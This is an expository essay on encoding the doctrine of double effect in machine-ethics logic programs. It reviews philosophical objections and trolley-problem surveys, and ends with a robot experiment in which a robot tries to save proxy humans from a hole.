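Warren Quinn proposed the rule about involvement in 1989. He used the term "harmful direct agency" for cases where people come to harm at least partly because the agent deliberately involves them in something that furthers his purpose, even if the harm itself is not useful. A modeller could apply this by listing the people each event involves. An act would then count as direct agency if an event involving someone is a but-for cause of the good effect and also brings harm to that person. In version A, the man's being on the track meets both conditions. In the switch case, nothing that happens to the workman helps the five. Lindner and Bentzen's encoding of Kant's second formula already lists whom each event affects, so this would be a modest addition to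 HERA.

Fischer and colleagues argue that Quinn's definition applies to people it should not. In their example, Jack wants to ask Mary for a date in the library, so he gets Sam to leave by inventing a story about music at the coffeehouse. A drunk driver kills Sam on the road. Jack involved Sam in something that served Jack's purpose, and Sam died as a result, but Jack was hardly aiming at evil. One could require the harm to come from the same aspect of the event that was useful to the agent. This would exclude Jack, who needed Sam out of the library but not on that road. It would also exclude Bennett's bomber, who needed people only to appear dead, so the definition seems to need a criterion of closeness after all.

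The example of Jack is less of a problem for a robot that checks its plans in advance, because its causal model contains only the consequences it predicts, and these would not normally include a drunken driver. The list of rights is a bigger difficulty. Quinn restricted his principle to cases in which the agent violates somebody's rights, because otherwise a commander who orders troops into a justified battle would be guilty of harmful direct agency towards them. Self-defence raises a similar problem. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (1994) describes a victim whose only protection against a murderous attacker is a flame-thrower at close range. Followers of Aquinas allow the victim to fire it, intending only to incapacitate the attacker. The equations for this case have the same structure as those for version A of the push, with the attacker's incapacity in place of the man's weight.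 A rule about involvement therefore forbids the kind of act that Aquinas introduced double effect to justify, unless the programmer adds that attackers have lost their right not to be burned.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Quinn thought that direct agency requires a greater benefit to justify it than indirect agency does, but he did not intend an absolute ban. His proposal is the only one of the three that comes close to a usable rule, but it needs two new lists and a scale. *Will the Real Closeness Problem Please Stand Up?* surveys the different versions of the objection and concludes that the strongest is still unsolved.

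### A painful vaccination

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test for means gets the push right under either description. It removes the man from the premises, not just his death, and without him nothing stops the trolley. The test goes wrong when the person who suffers the harm also receives the benefit. Suppose that a nurse vaccinates a child:

```
1  The nurse injects the child at time 0.
2  For every x, injecting x puts x in pain at time 1.
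3  For every x, injecting x makes x immune from time 2.
4  For every x, x is not immune at time 0.
```

The bad effect is the child's pain, and the good effect is the child's immunity. To find out whether the pain is a means, the program deletes every premise that names the child, which here is only line 1. This removes the injection, and in the event calculus things stay as they are unless an event changes them, so lines 2 to 4 prove that the child is not immune at time 2. The test therefore classes the pain as a means to immunity, and the means condition forbids the vaccination. But the pain does not contribute to the immunity, since the child would become just as immune under a local anaesthetic.

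Rewording one premise reverses the verdict. If line 4 reads "The child is not immune at time 0", the program deletes it as well. The remaining premises then can't prove whether the child is immune later. The test requires a proof that the good effect fails to occur, so the pain now counts as a side effect.

This is the right answer, but the program reaches it without checking what the pain does. The Stanford Encyclopedia mentions a dentist who probes a patient's teeth and asks where it hurts. That pain is a means, because it shows the dentist which tooth to treat. The test classes it as a means if the premise is that nobody's teeth have been treated yet, but as a side effect if the premise covers only this patient's teeth. In both cases, the result depends on how the starting conditions are worded, not on whether the pain contributes to the benefit.

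Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledged the underlying problem, which is that the definition stops being intuitive when two effects share an object. In their example, one effect is hitting a window with a bat and the other is the window's breaking. Deleting everything involved in the blow also deletes the window, so it cannot break.

The obvious repair is to remove the harm and leave the person, as HERA and Pereira and Saptawijaya's later programs do. The child then becomes immune without the pain, which is a side effect. But removing only the harm is what let the pusher off in version A. Each test succeeds where the other fails:

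| Harm | Test that removes the harm | Test that removes the person | What most readers of the doctrine would want |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death of the man on the bridge, version A | Side effect | Means | Means |
| Pain of a vaccination, general premises | Side effect | Means | Side effect |
| Pain of giving blood | Side effect | Means | Side effect |

One could use the person-removing test only when the victim and the beneficiary are different people. The test would then handle vaccination correctly, but it would still get blood donation wrong. Without the donor, the patient gets no blood, so the pain of the needle still counts as a means to somebody else's recovery. The donor is broadly in the same position as the man on the bridge, because each has a body that other people need and suffers when they use it.

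The donor has agreed, however, and the harm is tiny. The DCEC conditions do not include consent. A programmer could add it, or could adopt the weaker version of the doctrine, which allows a small harm even as a means if the benefit is large enough. Either change would limit the damage when the test misidentifies a means, but would not make such errors less likely.

### The loop case and triple effect

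Thomson used the loop case, in which only the workman's body keeps the trolley from reaching the five, to argue against the doctrine of double effect. As *The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao 2008) presents her argument, we should give up the doctrine because it forbids turning the trolley, which seems permissible. The doctrine forbids the turn because the bystander apparently intends the trolley to hit the workman. The program of Berreby and colleagues also forbids the turn, so it has the same problem.

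Frances Kamm's principle of triple effect is meant to save the permissive verdict. She illustrates it with hosts who want to have fun but would not hold a party if they had to clean up alone. They expect their guests to feel indebted and help, so they hold the party *because* the guests will feel indebted, but not *in order to* make them feel that way. In Kamm's view, the bystander turns the trolley to stop it from hitting the five from the front. This creates a new problem, because the trolley will now come at them from behind, but the workman's presence happens to solve it.

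Pereira and Saptawijaya's hand-written labels distinguish hitting a man already standing on the loop from hitting one the agent has placed there. A case by Derek Parfit fits neither label well. The trolley enters an empty loop and presses a lever, which drops a man from a bridge into its path. Nobody pushes him, but he was not already on the track. According to Otsuka (2008), in *Double Effect, Triple Effect and the Trolley Problem*, Parfit reported that Kamm considers turning the trolley permissible here, a verdict that a programmer could not have derived from the labels.

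In 2018 Matthew Peveler, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord returned to the subject in *Toward Automating the Doctrine of Triple Effect*, building on their earlier logic. A successful encoding would have to work out from the facts whether the agent acts because of a harm or in order to bring it about. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation of intentions, which they did not design for this purpose, comes surprisingly close. Let "hit" mean that the workman suffers a fatal blow:

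```
front     := not turn
hit       := turn
behind    := turn and not hit
five_die  := front or behind
```

To find what the bystander intends, we can guarantee each result in turn, with a cost of 1 for each death:

| What is guaranteed | Turn | Do not turn |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | −5 |
| The five survive | −1 | 0 |
| The workman suffers the blow | −1 | −6 |

Even if the blow were guaranteed, the bystander would still have reason to turn the trolley, because otherwise it would kill the five from the front. He therefore intends to save the five but does not intend the blow. In the footbridge case, guaranteeing that the man blocks the trolley makes pushing him pointless, so the pusher intends him to block it. The calculation also matches Kamm's view that a bystander may not turn the trolley onto an empty loop and then shove someone in front of it. If the alternatives include turning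 the trolley without shoving anyone, a guaranteed blow makes the shove unnecessary, so the bystander intends the blow.

A designer could therefore get Kamm's verdicts in all three cases by dropping the means condition and forbidding calculated intentions to harm, without labelling any killing by hand.

But the result depends on what "hit" means. In Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's own model of the loop, the hit also stops the trolley, so the bystander does intend it. Both models are reasonable descriptions of the loop.

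Liao thinks Kamm's own argument for the verdict fails. A collision from behind would kill the five just as a frontal one would, so the bystander has the same reason to prevent both, and it is implausible that he aims to prevent only the frontal one. This objection does not apply to the calculation above, because its utilities depend on who dies and not on where the trolley comes from.

Kamm also relied on signs of intention taken from the philosopher Michael Bratman. People who intend a result look for ways to achieve it, and try another way if the first one fails. She argued that the bystander need not do either. If the trolley were about to jump over the workman, for example, he need not give it the extra push that would make it hit him. Liao replies with a case set at a party. Your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts, unaware that it contains a kind he is deathly allergic to.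 You pass it intending his death, though you had no plan to kill him and would not try again if he decided not to eat any. Testers who looked for persistence as a sign of intention would wrongly clear a robot that behaved like this.

Liao doubts that the distinction matters morally, which is a more serious problem for any encoding. Suppose you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant for the pleasure of his company. You expect him to insist on paying, and you would not go if you had to pay. You do not invite him *in order to* make him pay, yet you are taking advantage of him. The bystander seems to take advantage of the workman too, and the workman, unlike the friend, gets nothing from it.

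Triple effect can also distinguish between very similar cases. Otsuka discusses a case by John Martin Fischer in which a ramp sends the trolley up into the man on the bridge, instead of sideways into a man on a loop. Otsuka agrees with Fischer that the direction cannot matter morally. If the trolley would come back down and kill the five unless the man stopped it, the ramp case has the same equations as the loop case. The calculation therefore permits sending the trolley up the ramp, but forbids pushing the same man off the same bridge to save the same five people. Otsuka concludes that Kamm has failed to separate the looping cases from the footbridge, and doubts that anyone else can.

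### Harm to oneself

Suppose the bystander on the bridge is heavy enough to stop the trolley, and jumps. Few people would call this wrong, and many would admire it. The jump fails the original DCEC conditions for the same reason as the push. Removing the jumper from the premises also removes the jump, so the trolley is no longer stopped and the jumper's death counts as a means.

Defenders of the doctrine have traditionally excused such acts by redescribing them. On this account, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to shield his comrades and merely foresees his death. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Shelly Kagan's objection that if somebody else shoved the soldier onto the grenade, we would certainly say that person intended the harm as a means. The soldier's body shields the others in the same way whether he jumps or is shoved, so the harm is just as much a means when he jumps.

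Govindarajulu and colleagues dropped the redescription in 2019 and amended the rule instead. The new version forbids using bad effects as means unless the agent knows that they fall only on itself. It therefore permits the agent to jump but still forbids pushing someone else.

The robot's name is not enough to express the word "itself". A robot may know from the fleet's records that an explosion will destroy only unit 7, without knowing that it is unit 7. If the condition requires only that unit 7 know that the harm falls only on unit 7, the robot satisfies it while believing that it is about to sacrifice another machine. A robot that knows "only I will be destroyed", but has forgotten its number, would not satisfy it. The exception needs the kind of belief that people express with the word "I", which philosophers call *de se*, Latin for "about oneself". The 2019 paper lists operators for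 such beliefs among the requirements for a logic of ethics, but leaves them out of the small calculus for which it sketches a proof algorithm.

Read literally, the exception is too narrow. If a father throws himself on a grenade, his children suffer as well, so the bad effects do not fall only on him. A better exception would consider only the harms that serve as means. His death shields his comrades, whereas his children's grief is a side effect to be weighed with the other good and bad effects.

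The amended condition may also be too broad. A healthy person who killed himself so that surgeons could give his organs to five patients would satisfy it. Traditional Catholic teaching condemns this as suicide, and many secular doctors would refuse to take part. The programmer could add suicide to the forbidden acts, but would then need to distinguish it from jumping in front of the trolley, which is the problem the amendment was supposed to avoid.

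The exception applies only to the means condition. The separate ban on intending bad effects is unchanged, and the jumper does not violate it because DCEC derives intentions from duties, not plans. If a designer adopted Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's calculation, which counts means as intended, the jumper would intend the trolley to hit him. If that counts as a bad effect, the jump would be forbidden again unless the ban had the same exception.

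### Doubts about the doctrine and about principles

All these repairs rest on the assumption that double effect is roughly right and the formulas capture it badly, which several philosophers reject. When Thomson changed her mind about the switch case in 2008, the doctrine lost one of its main supports. Alison McIntyre argued in 2001 that double effect does not explain why turning the trolley would be permissible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, some absolutist defenders, following Elizabeth Anscombe, deny that the principle gives anyone permission to turn the trolley. On their view, it only rules acts out, and an act that passes may still be wrong for other reasons, whereas the encodings generally treat any act that passes as permitted.

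Another objection is that an act's permissibility doesn't normally depend on the agent's intentions. In 1991 Thomson imagined a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a munitions factory next to a children's hospital. It would be very odd to answer that this depends on his intention in dropping the bombs. T. M. Scanlon developed the point in *Moral Dimensions* (2008). He argued that intentions help us judge how well someone deliberated, but that whether an act is permissible normally depends on the reasons for and against it. His view fits the example of the self-driving car that likes killing dogs, which should still hit the dog rather than the human.

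Defenders can reply that an intention guides what the agent does next, so it is more than a feeling that accompanies an act. If the civilians leave town before the raid, the tactical bomber still attacks the factory, while the terror bomber has to go after the civilians. This is a good reason to inspect the goals of a robot that revises its plans as circumstances change, since two such robots may propose the same first step and differ in every later one. But it is a better reason to check the robot's goals before deployment than to refuse a particular act because of them.

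Our moral verdict on a case may also influence how we describe it. Suppose someone turns a trolley away from a rare wildflower and onto a workman. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that we may be tempted to say this person intended the workman's death, though we would not say so of someone who turned it to save five people. The causal structure is the same in both cases. A programmer who lists intentions by asking what sounds right may therefore be entering the verdict that the program is supposed to derive.

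Jonathan Dancy's objection applies to every principle in this field. As the best-known moral particularist, he denies that moral judgement depends on general principles. He argues that the same fact can count in favour of an act in one case and against it, or not at all, in another. Having borrowed a book from you is normally a reason to return it to you, but not if I discover that you stole it from the library. Similarly, the fact that a harm serves as a means seems to count heavily against pushing the man off the bridge, but hardly against the soldier's covering the grenade, and not at all against the dentist's probing.

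Defenders of principles answer that such examples show only that the principles need exceptions. A logic program can express Dancy's example in one line:

```
return(book)  if borrowed(book), not stolen(book)
```

The rule is the same in both cases, even though the borrowing is a reason in only one of them. John Horty developed this reply systematically in *Reasons as Defaults* (2012), using a logic in which further information can defeat a reason.

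Dancy can respond that the exceptions have exceptions, and that no list of them will be complete. No number of thought experiments could prove this, since some finite set of rules fits any finite set of cases. The repairs to double effect don't refute it either, because so far each one has needed information that the previous version left out, such as who consented, who has which rights, or which robot is "I". Even if Dancy is right about morality as a whole, a robot that only gives vaccinations could manage with a short list of exceptions, though its designers would still have to know which unusual cases it will meet.

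## Experiments on how people judge the same cases

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord cited surveys of ordinary people as one reason for automating double effect, and others who have encoded the doctrine cite the same studies. Saying that people follow the doctrine can mean that they judge a harm more harshly when it serves as a means. It can also mean that they approve the acts the doctrine permits and condemn the ones it forbids, which a program with yes-or-no verdicts has to match. Most of the evidence supports only the first, weaker claim.

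### Four trolley cases

Hauser, Cushman and colleagues (2007), in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications*, put four cases to about 5,000 visitors to a website between September 2003 and January 2004. The visitors came from 120 countries, though mostly English-speaking ones. Three of the cases were the switch, the footbridge and the loop. In the fourth, a heavy object on the loop stops the train, and a man happens to be standing in front of it. The researchers asked whether the act was morally permissible and counted only each person's first answer:

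| Case | The one person's death is | Called the act permissible | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | A side effect | 89% | Permits |
| Loop with heavy object | A side effect | 72% | Permits |
| Loop | A means | 56% | Forbids |
| Footbridge | A means | 11% | Forbids |

The switch and the footbridge differ in several ways, because pushing also involves touching the victim and creates a new threat instead of redirecting an existing one. The two loop cases were meant to differ only in whether the collision with the man is a means. Approval differed by 16 percentage points between them, compared with 78 between the switch and the footbridge. The 16-point gap is statistically significant and appeared in every group large enough to test, whatever people's age, gender, religion or education. But more than half of the respondents approved of turning the train in the loop case where the collision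 is a means, which the program of Berreby and colleagues forbids.

Few individuals drew the distinction. Only 5.8% of people who judged both loop cases in one session gave different answers, perhaps because the cases look so alike. Hauser and colleagues therefore went back to people who had seen only one loop case and had answered as double effect predicts, and asked them about the other case an average of about 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, only 33% permitted the side effect and forbade the means, even though everyone's first answer had fitted the doctrine.

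### Judgments without reasons

The same study asked people to explain their judgments. Among 330 usable explanations from people who would turn the train but not push the man, 30% named a difference between the cases that could account for the two verdicts. Any factual difference counted, even the sex of the person acting. The share was 41% among those who had read some moral philosophy and 27% among the rest. For the loop cases, only three of 23 usable explanations named such a difference.

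Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, compared the means condition with two other principles. They gave 332 people 30 dilemmas, which formed 18 pairs that differed in one respect each. People rated each act or omission from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory), and then explained some of their differing ratings. In this table, the rating gap is the average over the six pairs for each principle:

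| Principle | Rating gap | Explanation fits the ratings | Unsure how to explain | Denied any moral difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm by action is worse than harm by omission | 0.9 | 81% | 5% | 2% |
| Harm as a means is worse than harm as a side effect | 0.5 | 32% | 22% | 17% |
| Harm with physical contact is worse than harm without it | 0.5 | 60% | 4% | 13% |

The gaps went in the predicted direction in all 18 pairs and were significant in 17. In one set of cases, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man in front of a runaway boxcar to slow it. People rated this 0.5 points lower than a version in which the lever diverts the boxcar and drops the man only as a side effect. They rated pushing the man by hand another 1.07 points lower. Here, touching the victim, which double effect does not mention, lowered ratings about twice as much as using his death.

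Engineers who build expert systems often interview experts and write down their rules. This method would have produced a rule about actions and omissions, because that is the principle most people can state. It would not have produced the doctrine of double effect, whose four conditions do not include that rule.

### Mikhail's moral grammar

John Mikhail, a legal scholar and one of Hauser's co-authors, has an explanation that suits programmers well. He compares moral judgment to grammar. Speakers of English can hear that a sentence is wrong without being able to state the rule it breaks, and linguists infer the rule from many such reactions. In the same way, Mikhail argues, people apply moral rules that they cannot put into words. On his account, a person who hears a trolley story unconsciously works out:

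1. the order of the events;
2. which events cause which;
3. which effects are good and which are bad;
4. what the agent is aiming at, what serves as a means and what is a side effect;
5. whether the act includes a wrong such as battery or homicide.

The mind then applies rules to this description, including a ban on intentional battery and a version of double effect. At the fourth step, it presumes that the agent aims at the good effect unless there is evidence of a worse aim. This would explain how people can judge a case when nobody has told them the agent's intentions. HERA and the DCEC encoding need those intentions as input.

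The fifth step also helps with the closeness problem. Battery is, roughly, harmful contact without consent. On Mikhail's account, it is already a battery when the trolley hits the man pushed from the footbridge, and the rescue depends on that impact, so the push is wrong even if his death is not what stops the trolley. A patient who agrees to an injection suffers no battery. Someone encoding the doctrine could use this idea by marking unwanted contact as a bad effect and adding a fact about consent.

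But the same rule forbids turning the trolley in the loop case, which most of Hauser's respondents allowed. Mikhail's account fits their answers better if the tacit rule makes an act seem worse but doesn't always lead people to judge it impermissible.

People's inability to state a rule is also weak evidence that they have one, since the pattern in their judgments could be a by-product of something else. Cushman and Young (2011) found that the distinction between means and side effects also affects non-moral judgments, and that it influences moral judgments through them. If people see a harm used as a means as more intentional or more clearly the agent's doing, they could produce Mikhail's pattern without a specifically moral rule about means. Cushman and colleagues had already doubted that a single mechanism was at work, because people can state the principle about actions much more easily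 than the one about means.

### Muscle force

Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, tried to find out what people object to in the push. They recruited people in public places in New York and Boston and gave each of them one of four versions of the footbridge case, with 72 to 160 people per version. The bystander either pushes a man off the bridge with his hands, pushes him with a pole, opens a trapdoor with a switch next to the man, or opens it with a distant switch. Participants rated the act on a nine-point scale of moral acceptability. Neither the bystander's distance from the man nor the use of a pole instead of bare hands made a significant difference. People rated the act less acceptable when the force on the man came from the bystander's own muscles, which the researchers call personal force.

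A smaller test with 91 online volunteers gave the same result. In the scenario, the only way to save five drowning swimmers is to get a passenger who cannot swim off a speedboat. On the seven-point scale, pushing him out by hand averaged 2.28, pushing him with an oar 2.33, and accelerating so that he fell off the back 3.3.

Another experiment, with 366 people, combined personal force with the means condition. It used the two loop cases and two new ones, in which the agent has to run across a narrow footbridge to reach the switch and either collides with a man and knocks him off or deliberately pushes him aside. Only the deliberate push got significantly lower ratings than the others. The two loop cases did not differ, which contradicts Hauser's result. Greene and colleagues attribute the discrepancy to the wording of the earlier study, in which the man himself was called a "heavy object"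 in only one of the loop cases.

They also reanalysed 19 dilemmas from the 2006 study. These are the average ratings, with 4 again meaning "permissible":

| | Harm as a means | Harm as a side effect | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| With personal force | 2.92 | 4.53 | 1.61 |
| Without personal force | 3.58 | 4.25 | 0.67 |

Muscle force affected people's judgments only when the harm was a means. The means condition affected judgments with or without muscle force, but its effect was more than twice as large when the agent used muscle force. The experiments suggest that the means condition has a modest influence by itself, and that the strong reaction to the footbridge case requires both muscle force and harm as a means.

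*Situational factors shape moral judgments in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Hartanto and Tiong, 2022) reports a replication in 45 countries. Personal force lowered approval in every cultural cluster. The evidence that personal force interacts with intention was clear in Western countries but inconclusive in the Eastern and Southern clusters, where the result depended on which participants the researchers excluded.

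Both of the encodings' tests for means classify the fall of the man on the narrow bridge as a side effect, because the agent would reach the switch just as well if the man survived the fall or had never been there. HERA would therefore permit both colliding with him and pushing him aside. Greene and colleagues, however, counted the deliberate push as a harmful means, though they conceded that, strictly speaking, the agent needs only the push and not the harm. They noted that one could say the same about the original footbridge case, so the closeness problem affects the design of experiments as well as programs.

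A designer could add personal force to the program to match people's ratings more closely, though a hospital would probably not want this. If force from a motor counts as muscular force, the robot would then be less likely to push someone with its arm than to drop him through a trapdoor.

### How much people disagree

*Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports the largest survey of the three classic cases. About 70,000 visitors to the Moral Machine, a website about the ethics of self-driving cars, answered all three in random order. The survey, offered in ten languages, showed pictures of the two possible outcomes in each case and asked what the man in blue should do. In each of the 42 countries, more people chose to sacrifice one person in the switch case than in the loop case, and more in the loop case than in the footbridge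 case.

Double effect predicts only part of this order. It predicts a difference in approval between the switch and the loop, which was 9 points. It treats the loop and the footbridge alike, but approval of those two differed by 21 points. The first difference varied much less across countries than the second.

The absolute levels vary widely between studies. *Tapped out or barely tapped?* compared regular and new workers on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. *Small-scale utilitarianism* asked villagers in a farming population in Nicaragua whether they would act, with about 32 people for each case.

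| Sample | Switch | Loop | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | 89% | 56% | 11% |
| Awad and colleagues, average of countries | 81% | 72% | 51% |
| Mechanical Turk, regular workers | 74% | | 26% |
| Mechanical Turk, newcomers | 83% | | 22% |
| Nicaraguan villagers | 94% | | 78% |

Some of this must come from the questions, because asking what someone should do differs from asking what is permissible. Some comes from the samples. About a third of Awad's respondents were young, college-educated men, and Awad and colleagues cite evidence that people born after 1990 are more willing to accept the push. In Nicaragua, the difference between the switch and the push was not statistically significant with so few people, although it was for a similar pair of cases about a stampede.

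These figures make it possible to check how often a yes-or-no rule would agree with a randomly chosen respondent. Double effect permits only the switch. Triple effect also permits the loop, and a rule of saving the greater number permits all three acts. Averaged over the three cases, the rates of agreement are:

| Rule | With Hauser's respondents | With Awad's respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Double effect | 74% | 53% |
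| Triple effect | 78% | 67% |
| Save the greater number | 52% | 68% |

Double effect does not rank first in either column, and in the larger survey it does little better than chance. The comparison may even overstate how well it matches people's judgments, since some respondents who thought the man in blue should not act may still have considered acting permissible. Three cases are too few to rank moral theories, but on this evidence a designer who wanted a robot to agree with as many people as possible would not choose double effect.

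A rule of this kind can do no better than match the majority in each case. Because Awad's respondents disagree with one another, the best possible score is 68%. A yes-or-no verdict also does not distinguish an act that 89% accept from one that 56% accept. The weaker, secular version of the doctrine could represent such degrees, but the ratings do not provide the scale it needs. A harmful means scores 0.67 points lower than a side effect, but a programmer cannot work out from that difference how many lives must be saved to justify a harmful means.

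People also doubt premises that are built into the programs. Greene and colleagues asked participants, after they had judged a case, how likely the plan was to work in real life. Those who expected a worse outcome than the story described had given the action lower ratings, even though they had been told to suspend disbelief. They may have invented the doubt afterwards to justify their answer. But if the doubt was real, some of the opposition to the push comes from doubting that a body would stop a trolley, and anyone who encodes the story's premises as certain will mistake that doubt for a moral objection.

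### Jumping a queue

A different line of research models when people think it is acceptable to break a rule they otherwise accept. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied the rule against jumping a queue. They described queues at a deli, an airport and a bathroom, varied the reason for going to the front, and asked whether it was acceptable. Someone who only wants a spoon from the counter has a better case than someone who is just impatient. They also asked about factors that might explain these judgments, such as how much the person gains, how much the people waiting lose, and what would happen if everybody with the same reason went to the front.

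Their model is a network of preferences that starts from the facts of the case, such as the place and the reason, then evaluates those facts, such as the effect on the people waiting, and finally judges whether jumping the queue is acceptable. The evaluations replace the list of exceptions in a logic program. A programmer who had written exceptions for spoons and missed flights would have to add another for a customer who got the wrong soup, whereas the network can treat the new case like an old one with similar drawbacks and benefits.

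The question about everybody doing it resembles Kant's universal law. In 2020 Levine, Max Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues published experiments in which people judged a harmless act more harshly if it would do damage when everyone who wanted to do it did so. This judgment depends on how many people are interested, which Olson's logic cannot express without words such as "most". It also depends on whether the result would be bad, whereas Korsgaard's test is whether the plan would defeat itself.

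Queues are an easier subject than killing because nearly everyone knows the rule and has seen people break it for good reasons, and a mistake wastes only a few minutes. A network fitted to judgments about delis and airports may not work for a hospital ward, where the rule and the stakes are both different. The network also reproduces what people accept but doesn't test whether they are right.

### Whether people want robots to follow the same rules

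All of these studies ask about human agents. Malle, Scheutz and colleagues (2015), in *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?*, made the first comparison with robots, in two online experiments with 316 people in total. A repairman or an advanced repair robot in a coal mine sees a runaway train with four miners on board. It can divert the train onto a side rail, where it will kill one miner. People then learned what the agent did, judged whether it was wrong, and gave it between 0 and 100 points of blame. These are the results of the second experiment:

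| | Human diverts | Human does nothing | Robot diverts | Robot does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called it morally wrong | 49% | 15% | 13% | 30% |
| Average blame | 60 | 12 | 40 | 29 |

People were far more willing to condemn the repairman for acting than for standing by, but they were more likely to judge the robot's behavior wrong when it stood by. A follow-up, *Which robot am I thinking about?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2016), found a similar asymmetry in blame in three more studies and reported that people seemed to picture a mechanical-looking robot.

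The effect depends on the case. In *May Machines Take Lives to Save Lives?*, Scheutz and Malle rewrote the story for 199 people so that hitting the single miner slows the train, which makes his death a means. Diverting the train was judged wrong by 36% and inaction by 16%, with no significant difference between the human and the robot. People judged the robot much more strictly than in the 2015 experiment, as the doctrine would predict, but they judged the human more leniently, which it would not predict. The comparison is shaky because the new story also put more emphasis on saving lives, and the earlier one was ambiguous about whether the death was a means.

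Komatsu, Malle and Scheutz (2021), in *Blaming the Reluctant Robot*, repeated the comparison in Japan and the United States. In their main experiment, the agent can stop the train by opening a chute, which also drops a miner to his death. They analysed the answers of 712 Japanese students and 422 Americans. Both groups combined gave these average levels of blame:

| | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
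| Opened the chute | 41.2 | 42.4 |
| Did nothing | 14.3 | 23.7 |

The robot again got more blame than the human for doing nothing, although the difference was not significant among the Americans alone. Judgments of what is permissible followed a different pattern. Among the Americans, 55% allowed the robot to open the chute and 57% allowed the human. Among the Japanese students, 51% allowed the robot and 40% allowed the human.

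These averages exclude participants who said that a robot is not a proper target of moral judgment or that the blame belongs to its designers. Among those who read about a robot, they made up about 19% of the Japanese participants and 25% of the Americans.

Several encodings make the robot do nothing when it cannot find a proof, and people seem less forgiving of this in a robot than in a human. But in the chute case, people still blamed the robot much more for acting than for refraining, so a designer should not conclude that a robot should act whenever it is in doubt.

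*Why people judge humans differently from machines* (2022) describes more than 80 randomised experiments that reached the broader conclusion that people judge machines by results and humans by intentions. If this is right, the conditions about intention, which took the encoders so much work, are the part of double effect that people care about least in a robot. But people do not always prefer the result with the most survivors. *Innocence over utilitarianism* reports eight experiments, with 3,752 participants, on rescues in which the robot had to get involved. People thought better of a robot that saved one innocent accident victim than of one that saved two people who had caused the accident. None of the encodings of double effect takes into account who caused the emergency.

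In 2025, Kneer and Viehoff called the different standards for humans and machines a "value fork". Because of this difference, even a perfect copy of people's judgments about one another could be the wrong target for a robot. Designers would have to decide whether the robot should do what people would accept from a human in its place or what they would accept from a robot.

### From approval to permission

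Either choice assumes that people's approval is a good guide to what a robot may do, which a survey cannot establish. A survey can show that 51% of respondents would push the man, but concluding that pushing him is permissible requires assuming that the majority is right about such things, which is a claim in moral philosophy.

The premise has strange results if it is applied strictly. In Awad's data, slightly more than 62% of the Vietnamese respondents favoured the push, so a robot that followed the local majority would push the man in Vietnam but not in a country where fewer than half were in favour. Approval was higher in countries with high relational mobility, where people can easily replace old friends with new ones, and the correlation was 0.64 for the footbridge case. Awad and colleagues suggest that where friends are hard to replace, people avoid opinions that make them look untrustworthy.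 This may well explain the answers, but it doesn't help to decide whether killing the man on the bridge is permissible.

Philosophers who defend double effect use intuitions more cautiously, as evidence that a theory has to account for. Surveys can strengthen this evidence by showing that many non-philosophers share an intuition, but they can also weaken it. Greene and colleagues argue that if the intuition behind the doctrine is strong mainly when muscle force is involved, its defenders have to explain why they trust the influence of the means condition and dismiss the influence of force. A defender could answer that people, on reflection, stand by the means condition and disown the role of physical force. The explanations collected in 2006 do not support this answer, because people were slightly more likely to deny that the difference between means and side effects mattered than to deny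 that physical contact did. That leaves the defender with philosophical arguments for the means condition, which may be good but do not depend on how many people share the intuition.

Surveys are better suited to predicting whether people will accept a robot. The most relevant result may be from Bigman and Gray's *People are averse to machines making moral decisions*. In nine studies, they found that people did not want machines to make moral decisions at all, in part because machines lack a complete mind. The decisions included medical and military ones, which are among the uses that researchers who encode double effect have in mind.

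## Robots and agents that ran on encoded principles

Few robots have made moral decisions by following an encoded principle. Vanderelst and Winfield (2017) knew of only two projects that had given real robots even limited moral principles, since most other work was theoretical or ran in simulation. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, Blum and Liu, 2014) describes one of them, which tested whether a small wheeled robot could keep other robots out of a hole.

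### Two humans and a hole

The robot, named A after Asimov, had to cross an arena of 220 by 180 centimetres to reach a goal, with a virtual hole 60 centimetres square in the way. A second robot, H, stood in for a human. H could not detect the hole and drove straight at it, but it swerved to avoid obstacles, so A could save H by getting in its way.

Every half second, a program called the consequence engine simulated about 30 possible moves for A, looking ten seconds ahead, and predicted what would happen to both robots. A simplified example in the paper rates danger from 0 (safe) to 10 (fatal) for four moves:

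| A's move | Danger to A | Danger to the human |
|---|---|---|
| Ahead and left | 0 | 10 |
| Straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Ahead and right, into the human's path | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

If the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the rule selects a move that is safe for the robot. Otherwise it selects the move that is least dangerous for the human, which here means risking a collision. The real robot approximated this rule by scoring each move. The score favoured moves towards the goal, and it gave more weight to moves towards the human when the engine predicted that the human was in danger.

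When H was the only proxy human, A intercepted it in every run. The researchers then added a second, H2, at the same distance from the hole. In 33 runs, A saved one of them 16 times, both 3 times and neither 14 times. Winfield (2014) explained in a blog post that A had enough time to save one even in the runs where it saved neither. It would start towards one, detect the danger to the other, turn round and arrive too late for both. He called this dithering. The engine starts afresh every half second, so A isn't committed to a rescue it has begun. A succeeded in some runs because small random differences between runs made it detect one danger first.

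Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for choosing between the two, because they thought such a rule should rest on ethical rather than engineering grounds. This is a good reason not to program a preference for one kind of person, but a rule to finish a rescue once begun favours nobody and would probably have saved someone in most of the 14 failures. A reader of the blog pointed out that robots in Asimov's novel *The Robots of Dawn* similarly choose at random between equal harms and stick to their choice.

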